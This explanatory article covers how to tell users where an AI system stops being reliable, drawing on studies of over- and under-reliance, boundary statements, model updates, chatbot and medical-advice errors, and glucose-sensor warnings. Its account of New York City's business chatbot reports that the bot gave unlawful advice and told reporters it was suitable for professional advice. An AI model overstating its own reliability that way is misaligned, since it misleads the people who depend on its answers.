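# How to tell users where an AI system stops being reliable and when to step in

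## What does a user need to know in order to stop relying on an AI system at the right time?

Guidance for users on when to stop relying on an AI system covers where the system works well enough to depend on, which signs should prompt them to check or reject its output, and how to halt it. Such guidance appears in manuals, on-screen warnings, training courses and alarms. It matters for chatbots, for software that recommends decisions to doctors or loan officers, for cars that steer themselves on some roads, and for AI agents, which take a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. The end user is the person who works with the system or consults it. The provider develops the system or places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital, bank or city government.

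In an everyday example, New York City launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY published the results of testing it with ordinary questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) recounts that the bot's answers allowed businesses to take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which city rules forbid. At the time, the page carried a note that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city then added a more prominent notice telling users to double-check the bot's information and not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Reporters and readers found the known errors through testing, not through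 a recorded loss.

Shopkeepers who followed the new notice strictly could hardly have used the bot, because questions about tips or cash payments are legal questions. If they treated the notice as boilerplate, they had no way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Reliance and its two errors

Users rely on an AI system when they let its output or actions determine what they do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reliance is conduct, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a system has relied on it, whatever they think of the system. Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both.

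Someone who accepts everything from an AI system that is usually right will usually be right too, but will also adopt every one of its errors, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure the difference between the two. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice, and then decided again. This design lets researchers count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right rejected bad advice.

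The same people can both reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes quiz games in which human teams played with two AI helpers. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and they abandoned 1.7% of their initially correct answers because of wrong advice. These percentages have different bases, so we can't tell from them which error lost the teams more points. Both rates rose sharply when agreement was misleading. If one helper confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team missed the other helper's correct advice 64.5% of the time. If both helpers agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned more than 10% of their initially correct answers.

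### What knowing the boundary is worth

A system's boundary separates the tasks and conditions in which it is reliable enough to use from those in which it is not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the source of the term, defines an AI system's "error boundary" as a function that marks, for each input, whether the system's output is correct. In the paper's example, a hospital tool predicts which patients will be readmitted but makes errors on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can override the tool for those patients and accept its advice for the rest, while a doctor who is mistaken about the boundary will accept some bad recommendations and reject some good ones.

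An invented example quantifies the value of that knowledge. A tool handles 100 cases, 80 ordinary and 20 unusual. It is right on 95% of the ordinary cases and 30% of the unusual ones. The user, working alone, is right on 70% of each kind.

| What the user does | Correct on 80 ordinary cases | Correct on 20 unusual cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 76 | 6 | 82 |
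| Never follows the tool | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Follows it only on ordinary cases | 76 | 14 | 90 |

A user who knows when to stop following the tool gets 8 more answers right than one who always follows it. The whole gain comes from the 20 unusual cases, where the user is right 70% of the time and the tool 30% (20 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 8). Telling users the tool's overall accuracy would not produce this gain, because a user who knows only that the tool is right 82% of the time, against 70% for their own judgement, does best to always follow it.

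Too much suspicion cancels the gain. Each time the user mistakes an ordinary case for an unusual one, they lose a quarter of a correct answer on average (0.95 − 0.70). A user who handles all 20 unusual cases and 32 of the ordinary ones without the tool is back to 82 correct answers. Even a user who draws the boundary correctly does not rely on the tool perfectly, because they still adopt its 4 errors on ordinary cases and miss out on its 6 correct answers on unusual ones. If the tool's errors and the user's errors are independent, someone who could pick out the correct answer whenever either of them had it would get about 95 right.

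The example treats all errors as equally serious. In practice some do far more harm than others, and the more harm a mistake would do, the more reliable the system must be before a user should accept its advice. Bansal and colleagues built this into a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated system called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that computed the right answer, but earned nothing for doing so. With these payoffs, workers should accept Marvin's advice only where it is right more than 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16.

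The workers learned Marvin's boundary slowly. One worker, whose Marvin erred on small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones, and made most of the wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds. Workers scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably made the results look better. Unlike most users of AI, the workers also found out after every round whether they had chosen well. A shopkeeper who follows a wrong answer about tips may learn of the mistake months later, or never, and so has little chance of working out the boundary from experience.

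Sometimes a user cannot tell which side of the boundary a case falls on. An intervention trigger helps in such cases. It is an observable sign, stated in advance, that should make the user check, override, take over or stop. Getting a different answer to a repeated question could be one such trigger. A tenants' lawyer asked New York's chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and it answered with a flat no. When The Markup asked the question twice more in the same words, it got drastically different replies from the one the lawyer had received. Anyone can notice such a change without knowing housing law.

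### Three kinds of stopping

"Stop" can refer to three different acts, and different people have the power to perform them.

An end user can discard a single output, by ignoring an answer or overriding a recommendation, while leaving the system running, and may well accept the next output. Discarding a chatbot's answer requires no special control and usually no one's permission. But an agent may have already acted by the time the user rejects its output, for example by sending a message, and the user then has to reverse the action instead of ignoring a suggestion.

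Taking the task back means finishing it another way, as when a driver resumes steering. To do this, the end user needs a working control and enough time and skill to carry on. The end user depends on the provider, who designs the control, and at work also on the deployer, who decides whether staff may use it.

Suspension means stopping all use of the system until someone fixes the problem. An individual can stop using the system themselves, but only the deployer can suspend it for a whole organisation, and only the provider can withdraw it from everyone.

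The European Union's AI Act divides the powers in much this way for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, decide against using it in a particular situation, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The provider's options, under the European Commission's *Article 20*, are to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform to the Act. The deployer's duty does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Act's definition of a deployer,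 which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes, also excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person who consults a chatbot at home has no deployer to suspend it on their behalf.

Business owners in New York could ignore the bot's answers from the first day, but only the city could shut it down. The city shared the provider's role with Microsoft, which supplied the underlying AI service, and Nuvalence, a contractor that worked with the city on the tool. Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot running in 2024 while the city tried to fix it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, about 22 months after the first published tests.

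### From doubt to a changed decision

A user has to take several steps to avoid acting on a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against a source other than the system itself, and a user can attempt this without finding the error. Reliance is whether the response ends up affecting the decision. The shopkeeper who got the wrong answer about tips has to suspect it, find and understand the city's actual rule, and then change the payroll, even if the bot's answer was more convenient.

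Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that half of users doubt a wrong answer, half of those check it, and half of the checks uncover the error. One user in eight then has evidence against the answer. A warning that made every user doubt the answer would raise this only to one in four if the other two rates stayed the same. Some users will reject an answer on suspicion alone, but they will reject correct answers too.

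A message that succeeds at one step can therefore still fail at the next. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

Checking can also fail even when it is easy, because consulting another source does not guarantee that a user will find the error. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, the chatbot named the Anopheles mosquito, rather than a tigress from Champawat, as the single man-eating animal that had killed the most people. Participants were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked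 regardless of the question and others never did. Their choice depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Using ordinary web search was not associated with greater accuracy, but consulting a second AI system was. Participants chose their own sources, so the comparison does not prove that the second system caused the improvement, and at ten pence a question they had little reason to search hard.

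### Trust and reliance

These distinctions come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and in particular from research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more likely when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Users will likewise learn to ignore an intervention trigger that appears too often in harmless cases.

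*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See explain both failures in terms of trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and in their words trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and Raees and Papangelis note that some have to rely on systems they do not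 trust.

Trust questionnaires are a poor guide to what people will do. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than those who scored low (18.7%). Self-assessment has a similar weakness. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who felt their trust matched a system's performance also reported relying on it more. The survey did not measure how well the systems performed, so it cannot show whether that reliance was justified.

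Calibration is the match between a person's confidence in a system and how often the system is right. Lee and See treat it as one requirement of well-placed trust. Another is functional specificity, meaning that trust varies with the function or mode in use. The user in the 100-case example could be perfectly calibrated overall, with 82% confidence in a tool that is right 82% of the time, and still accept its 14 errors on the unusual cases.

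## What should users be told about where a system is reliable?

Since an overall accuracy figure does not tell users which answers to reject, they need a boundary statement, which describes the system's boundary in terms they can recognise. A complete one has six parts:

- the tasks for which the provider built and tested the system
- the tasks for which nobody should use it, and why
- the conditions that make it less accurate
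- how often it is right on each important kind of case
- what changed at the last update, including anything that got worse
- what to do when a case falls outside the boundary

European law requires providers of high-risk systems to supply several of these parts. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) use the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how a system performs on particular kinds of cases.

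Two of Microsoft's guidelines for designers of AI products cover what to tell users about reliability. *Make clear what the system can do* (2021) recommends helping users understand which tasks and settings a product supports. Its example is a fitness tracker that counts steps for walking and running but may not be able to track cycling or sleep quality. *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* (2021) recommends also helping users understand how often the system makes mistakes at its intended tasks. The same tracker may miss steps on hills or stairs, and may mistake sitting in a swing for walking. A parent who knows this can discount steps recorded at the playground, which a warning that "accuracy may vary" would not help them do.

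Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* adds that users should know what kinds of mistakes to expect as well as how many. Rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so a system with a low error rate still needs a boundary statement. The framework also warns that many measures against over-reliance can backfire. For example, simply showing sources beside an answer can make people trust it more. Providers therefore have to test boundary statements on users.

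### Documents that already state part of the boundary

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that developers publish with a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for different groups and conditions. The card covers much of what a boundary statement needs, but its usual readers are developers deciding whether to build on the model. A nurse or loan officer works with a finished product and may never learn which model it contains. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) include model cards among the tools for responsible AI. They criticise such tools for focusing too heavily on technical stages and technical staff, and cite research finding that existing tools often treat end users as an afterthought.

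The "Model Facts" label is written for a different reader, the clinician who makes decisions with a model's help. Sendak, Gao and colleagues designed it at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation in North Carolina and describe it in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (2020). The one-page label is meant to ensure that clinicians know "how, when, how not, and when not" to use the model's output. *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of the institute's methods, compares it to the product information for food and drugs. The label gives the model's name, version and locale, a summary, how the model calculates a risk score, its validation performance, its uses and directions, and warnings. A doctor can see from the version number that the model has changed, but not what has changed.

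One such sheet shows why excluded tasks need their own entry. It accompanied a model that predicts, at admission, whether an adult patient will die in hospital, and it included a warning that clinicians should not use the score to limit treatment or to decide who gets priority for intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* explains that the model estimates the risk of death over the whole stay, and that treatment during the stay can lower this risk. An earlier model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients survived more often because their hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who withheld intensive care because of the low score would remove the treatment that had lowered the patient's risk.

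A score like this could be accurate for every patient in the records and still be dangerous for that purpose, so no accuracy figure would reveal the problem. The team decided it needed a fact sheet after talking with end users about how they might use the output. Other providers could also find tasks to exclude by asking users what they plan to do with a system.

Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted this information to be available at all times, preferably inside the software. They suggested using familiar statistical terms, such as false positives, instead of developers' jargon.

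For vehicles, engineers specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving automation feature should work, such as types of road, places, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, a domain might be "divided motorways, below 60 km/h, in daylight, without heavy rain". Drivers can see most of these conditions, and a car can check some of them automatically. But engineers write the domain mainly to guide design and testing, and drivers usually see a simplified version in the owner's manual. The domain also doesn't include error rates, and the feature can still handle some situations within it badly.

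### Boundaries that people can learn

Whether a short statement can accurately describe where a system stops being reliable depends on the pattern of the system's errors. Bansal and colleagues studied this in their assembly-line game by varying how strictly the errors of Marvin, the simulated adviser, followed a rule.

In the strictest version, Marvin erred on every object that matched the rule, such as small circles, and on no others. In two looser versions, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of matching objects and was still always right about the rest. Workers found these versions harder, but they improved with practice and eventually chose well. When Marvin erred on 85% of matching objects and 15% of the rest, workers hardly improved, and the share making the better choice stayed close to 50%.

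The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents a round. When it was wrong 15% of the time, accepting earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1), so workers had much less to gain from learning when to accept.

Even so, the results suggest that a warning such as "unreliable for small circles" is useful if the system is dependable on everything else, even if it sometimes gets small circles right. If the system also makes unpredictable errors elsewhere, the warning gives users false reassurance about those other cases.

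The wording must also refer to features the user can see. If a hospital tool's errors depend on a laboratory trend that does not appear on the doctor's screen, they will look random to the doctor. Listing every detail does not solve this, because workers generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider all this when choosing a model. If two models have similar accuracy, the researchers prefer the one with more regular errors, and they would sometimes give up a little accuracy to get it.

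### Updates that move the boundary

An update can change where a system is reliable, making what users have learned about it wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has used a 95% accurate tool for a year and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The tool now makes fewer errors overall, but they occur in cases the doctor no longer checks.

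The researchers tested this with Marvin over 150 rounds. An update after round 75 raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, a Marvin that had erred on all blue squares now erred only on small ones. These workers scored higher than workers whose Marvin never changed. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. These workers scored lower than those who had no update, even though Marvin's advice had become more accurate. Performance later stabilised, which suggests that much of the harm came from having to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

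To see whether real systems change in this way, Bansal and colleagues calculated a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved predictions in all six comparisons, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest figure was for a model of hospital deaths. Few product updates involve 25 times as much data, so ordinary updates may disrupt users less. Penalising new errors during training also raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

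An update notice therefore has to list the cases where the system got worse. Under another Microsoft guideline, designers should inform users when a system adds or updates capabilities. A notice that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98% would encourage the doctor in the example to check even less, although it might seem to satisfy this guideline.

### Why chatbots resist boundary statements

A tool that predicts hospital readmissions does one task with one kind of input, but a general-purpose chatbot accepts any text, so its provider cannot list in advance everything people will ask. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) note that many uses have no standard test. For example, a business owner who wants a chatbot to answer clients' emails will find no benchmark for that job.

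A chatbot's errors also don't always follow patterns that a user would recognise. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly tracked which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed a very similar question. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. A provider would have had trouble warning users about such errors by topic or difficulty. Far stronger models have since replaced Llama-2 70B.

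If users aren't told where a system is reliable, they infer it from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues show how this can make a better model less reliable in use. Suppose chatbot A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. Chatbot B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who discovers that A can only do arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. The same user may conclude that B is good at mathematics in general. If they then ask B equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

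The general formula for accuracy in use is a sum over all possible questions:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the share of people's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes the shares in advance. In practice, people choose what to ask based on what they believe the model can do.

To study those beliefs, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers focused the survey on pairs that were more likely to prompt a change. A statistical model trained on the results predicted that people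 would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Seeing a language model fail at an easy question tended to lower expectations for a hard one, while seeing it succeed made little difference.

Vafa and colleagues then used these predictions to score eight language models on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who requires more than 99%, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best, at 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

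The reversal is small, however, and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. Judging by the figures, people would give those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever of the eight models produced them. This is stronger evidence that people have trouble predicting chatbots' errors in general than that larger models pose a special problem. The survey also showed people only one previous answer at a time, and their expectations may have changed as they gained experience with chatbots.

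### Why a test score is not reliability in use

People can also get poor results from a model that can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

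The researchers measured how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario directly | 94.9% on average |
| Model mentions a condition in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant includes a condition in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of identifying a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

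Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the participant's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models made errors too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

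Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score would not show that they are. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were higher than the results with participants in 26 of 30 comparisons, and largely uncorrelated with them. Simulated patients, played by a language model, also got better results than the real participants and only weakly predicted how those participants did.

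The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) notes that people working with AI systems often do worse than the systems do alone. One cause identified in its experiments is that people misjudge the AI's competence and their own.

A model's test score can therefore differ from its reliability when people use it. A patient who read that these chatbots identified a relevant condition 95% of the time would have seen a figure nearly three times too high for people like them. To find the right figure for a boundary statement, a provider has to recruit people who resemble the intended users, let them ask in their own words, and count how often they reach the right answer.

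### A general warning rewritten

A provider or deployer can make it easier to say where a chatbot stops being reliable by restricting it to one job and testing it on that job. The example statement below replaces the general warning "This tool can make mistakes." It describes PermitGuide, an invented chatbot for shop and restaurant owners in an invented city, and all its figures are made up.

| Part | Text for users |
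|---|---|
| Intended tasks | Use PermitGuide to find out which city permits your shop or restaurant needs, what they cost and where to apply. |
| Excluded tasks | Do not use it for questions about wages, tips, leave or rent. It searches only the city's permit rules, and other laws apply to these questions. |
| Conditions that reduce accuracy | It is less reliable if a rule changed in the past 60 days or if your business needs permits from more than one department. |
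| Accuracy by kind of case | In October, 300 business owners tried it with their own questions. They identified the right permits in 93 of 100 cases that involved one department, and in 64 of 100 that involved several. A correct answer to a simple question does not mean that it will get a complicated one right. |
| Last update | We changed the underlying model on 1 September. Answers about outdoor seating improved. Answers about food trucks got worse, from 90 correct in 100 to 71. Check these even if you relied on them before. |
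| Outside the boundary | Do not act on the answer. For permits, call the business helpline before you apply or pay. For wages, tips and leave, contact the labour office. For rent, contact the housing office. |

A shopkeeper with a question about tips could see from this statement, before typing anything, that PermitGuide is the wrong place to ask. The excluded tasks and the telephone numbers therefore belong beside the box where users type, and the other details can go behind a link. The city would have to repeat its tests whenever the underlying model changed, or the accuracy figures would be out of date. If it could not afford to retest, it could still list the intended and excluded tasks and explain where else to get an answer.

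## Which warning signs should make a user step in?

According to the statement for PermitGuide, the invented chatbot, people find the right permits in 93 of 100 simple cases. A shopkeeper cannot tell from this whether their own case is one of the other seven, so they also need intervention triggers, which are warning signs that they should step in.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways users come to doubt a response. A user may notice something odd in it, such as a contradiction or a clash with what they already know. Or they may know that a type of content, such as figures, policy terms or citations, often contains errors, and be wary however good the response looks. Users can also find warning signs elsewhere, including in later events, news about the system and their own behaviour.

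| Where the sign appears | Example | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The case falls outside the system's stated scope | Take over and handle the case another way |
| Output | Two answers conflict, or a source is missing or will not open | Check the claim against an independent source |
| Outcome | An independent measurement disagrees with the output | Override the output, and suspend use if the disagreement persists |
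| System | The provider announces an update or a recall | After an update, check the kinds of case it affects; after a recall, suspend use |
| User | The user is distressed, feels unable to decide without the system, or has used it for hours | Take over: end the session and decide alone or with another person |

The right action depends on how strongly the sign points to an error and how many outputs it puts in doubt. A dead link is only grounds for suspicion, so it calls for a check. A reliable measurement that contradicts an output is evidence that this output is wrong, while a recall casts doubt on all the system's outputs. AI agents and driving systems have additional warning signs, such as an unexpected action or a request to take the wheel.

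Warning signs in the input have an advantage because users can act on them before reading a persuasive answer. It is less clear whether people do so. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared how closely people examine answers on error-prone topics and on safer ones.

### The instructions for a glucose sensor

Makers of glucose sensors already give patients most of these kinds of triggers. A continuous glucose monitor has a small sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends readings to a phone or receiver. People with diabetes use the readings to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take. The comparison holds even if the sensor contains no AI, because its users also rely on output that is usually right but can harm them when it is wrong. For example, *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* explains that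 a falsely high reading may lead someone to inject too much insulin, which can push their glucose dangerously low.

In the user guide for its G7 sensor, Dexcom tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when their symptoms and the sensor disagree. In the guide's example, a user feels shaky and sweaty just before dinner, but the screen shows 123 mg/dL, which is within the normal range. They should wash their hands, prick a finger and test the blood. If the meter's value matches their symptoms, they should base their treatment on it.

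The guide also covers signs in the input and output. Dexcom has not evaluated the sensor in people on dialysis and tells them not to use it. Patients who take hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and blood disorders, should not base treatment on the sensor's readings, because the drug makes them too high. If the screen is missing the number or the trend arrow, the user should use the meter. Warning signs help only users who can act on them, and Dexcom advises against the sensor altogether for people who can't or won't use a meter when their symptoms don't match the sensor's readings.

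Hospital staff have a more exact version of the rule. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends a blood test when the sensor and the patient's symptoms disagree. Staff should recalibrate the sensor, if possible, when the two results differ by more than 20% for readings above 5.6 mmol/l, or by more than 1.1 mmol/l for lower readings. If the gap persists, they should replace the sensor or stop using it.

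Symptoms cannot reveal every fault. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true level. In November 2025, Abbott wrote to customers asking them to check their sensor's serial number and stop using any affected sensor immediately. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Patients who noticed no mismatch between their symptoms and the readings would have had no reason to check them with a finger-prick test, so they depended on being told about the fault.

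The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* concerns Dexcom receivers with a speaker fault that could make users miss alerts about dangerous glucose levels. If users rely only on the device's own alarm, silence may mean either that all is well or that the alarm has broken. A symptom such as shakiness is a separate warning sign because it doesn't depend on the speaker.

### How people respond to signs in an answer

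A chatbot user rarely has a decisive test of an answer and usually has to judge it by its explanation and sources, which affect people in different ways. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw one response from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

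| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed when Theta was right | Participants who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. When the response had both, agreement with wrong answers was only 1.3 points lower than when it had neither. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

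When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how explanations and sources affect people's agreement than of how often people agree with chatbots in general.

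Some of the explanations also contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In this small set, contradictions appeared only in explanations for wrong answers, but in just 3 of those 12, and in none of the 12 for right answers. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not insert the contradictions, which arose in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

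People can also react to signs that carry no information. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta gave no sources. But the researchers had removed the sources from right and wrong answers equally, so a missing source was no clue to whether an answer was right. Outside the experiment it may be a better clue, but the user should still check the answer before rejecting it.

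A link that will not open has the same limitation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open. 3% to 13% of all links did not open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed.

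A user cannot tell from an error message alone whether an AI system invented a link or the link once led to a real page. Every dead link from four OpenAI models appeared to be invented, but about 65% of those from OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in several steps and writes long reports, had once led to real pages.

Providers can also remove this warning sign without making the claims any more accurate. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of cited links that were dead fell below 1%. But a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

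### When a check is worth the time

Checking every suspicious output may cost more than the errors would. A user should check when the expected saving is larger than the cost:

P(error | sign) × P(check catches the error) × loss avoided > cost of checking

The first term is the probability that an output showing the sign is wrong. It depends on how common errors are, how often wrong outputs show the sign, and how often right outputs show it.

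Suppose a sign appears in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Suppose also that a check takes five minutes and always catches the error. The table compares a system that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time.

| In 1,000 outputs | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with the sign | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Right outputs with the sign | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
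| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 40 of 135, about 30% | 8 of 107, about 7.5% |
| A check pays if an error costs more than | about 17 minutes | about 67 minutes |

The last row divides the five minutes by the share of flagged outputs that are wrong (5 ÷ 0.296 ≈ 17 and 5 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 67). Users can express other kinds of harm in minutes by asking how much time they would give up to avoid them. A clumsy sentence in an internal note may do less than 17 minutes of harm, but a missing permit could close a shop for a day.

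Outputs without the sign can be wrong too. At the 5% error rate, 10 of the 865 unflagged outputs contain errors, so checking those saves time only if an error would waste more than about seven hours. At the 1% rate, the threshold is about 37 hours. The sign is therefore useful for errors that would waste a moderate amount of time. At the 5% rate, a user can skip checking even flagged outputs if an error would waste less than 17 minutes, and should check every output if it would waste more than about seven hours.

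People who check an AI system's answers still often miss errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. If opening a source caused the whole difference, it prevented about one in six of the mistakes people would otherwise have made. It may have prevented fewer, because people who chose to open sources may also have been more careful. The sources were all genuine and mostly accurate, which made checking easier than it often is.

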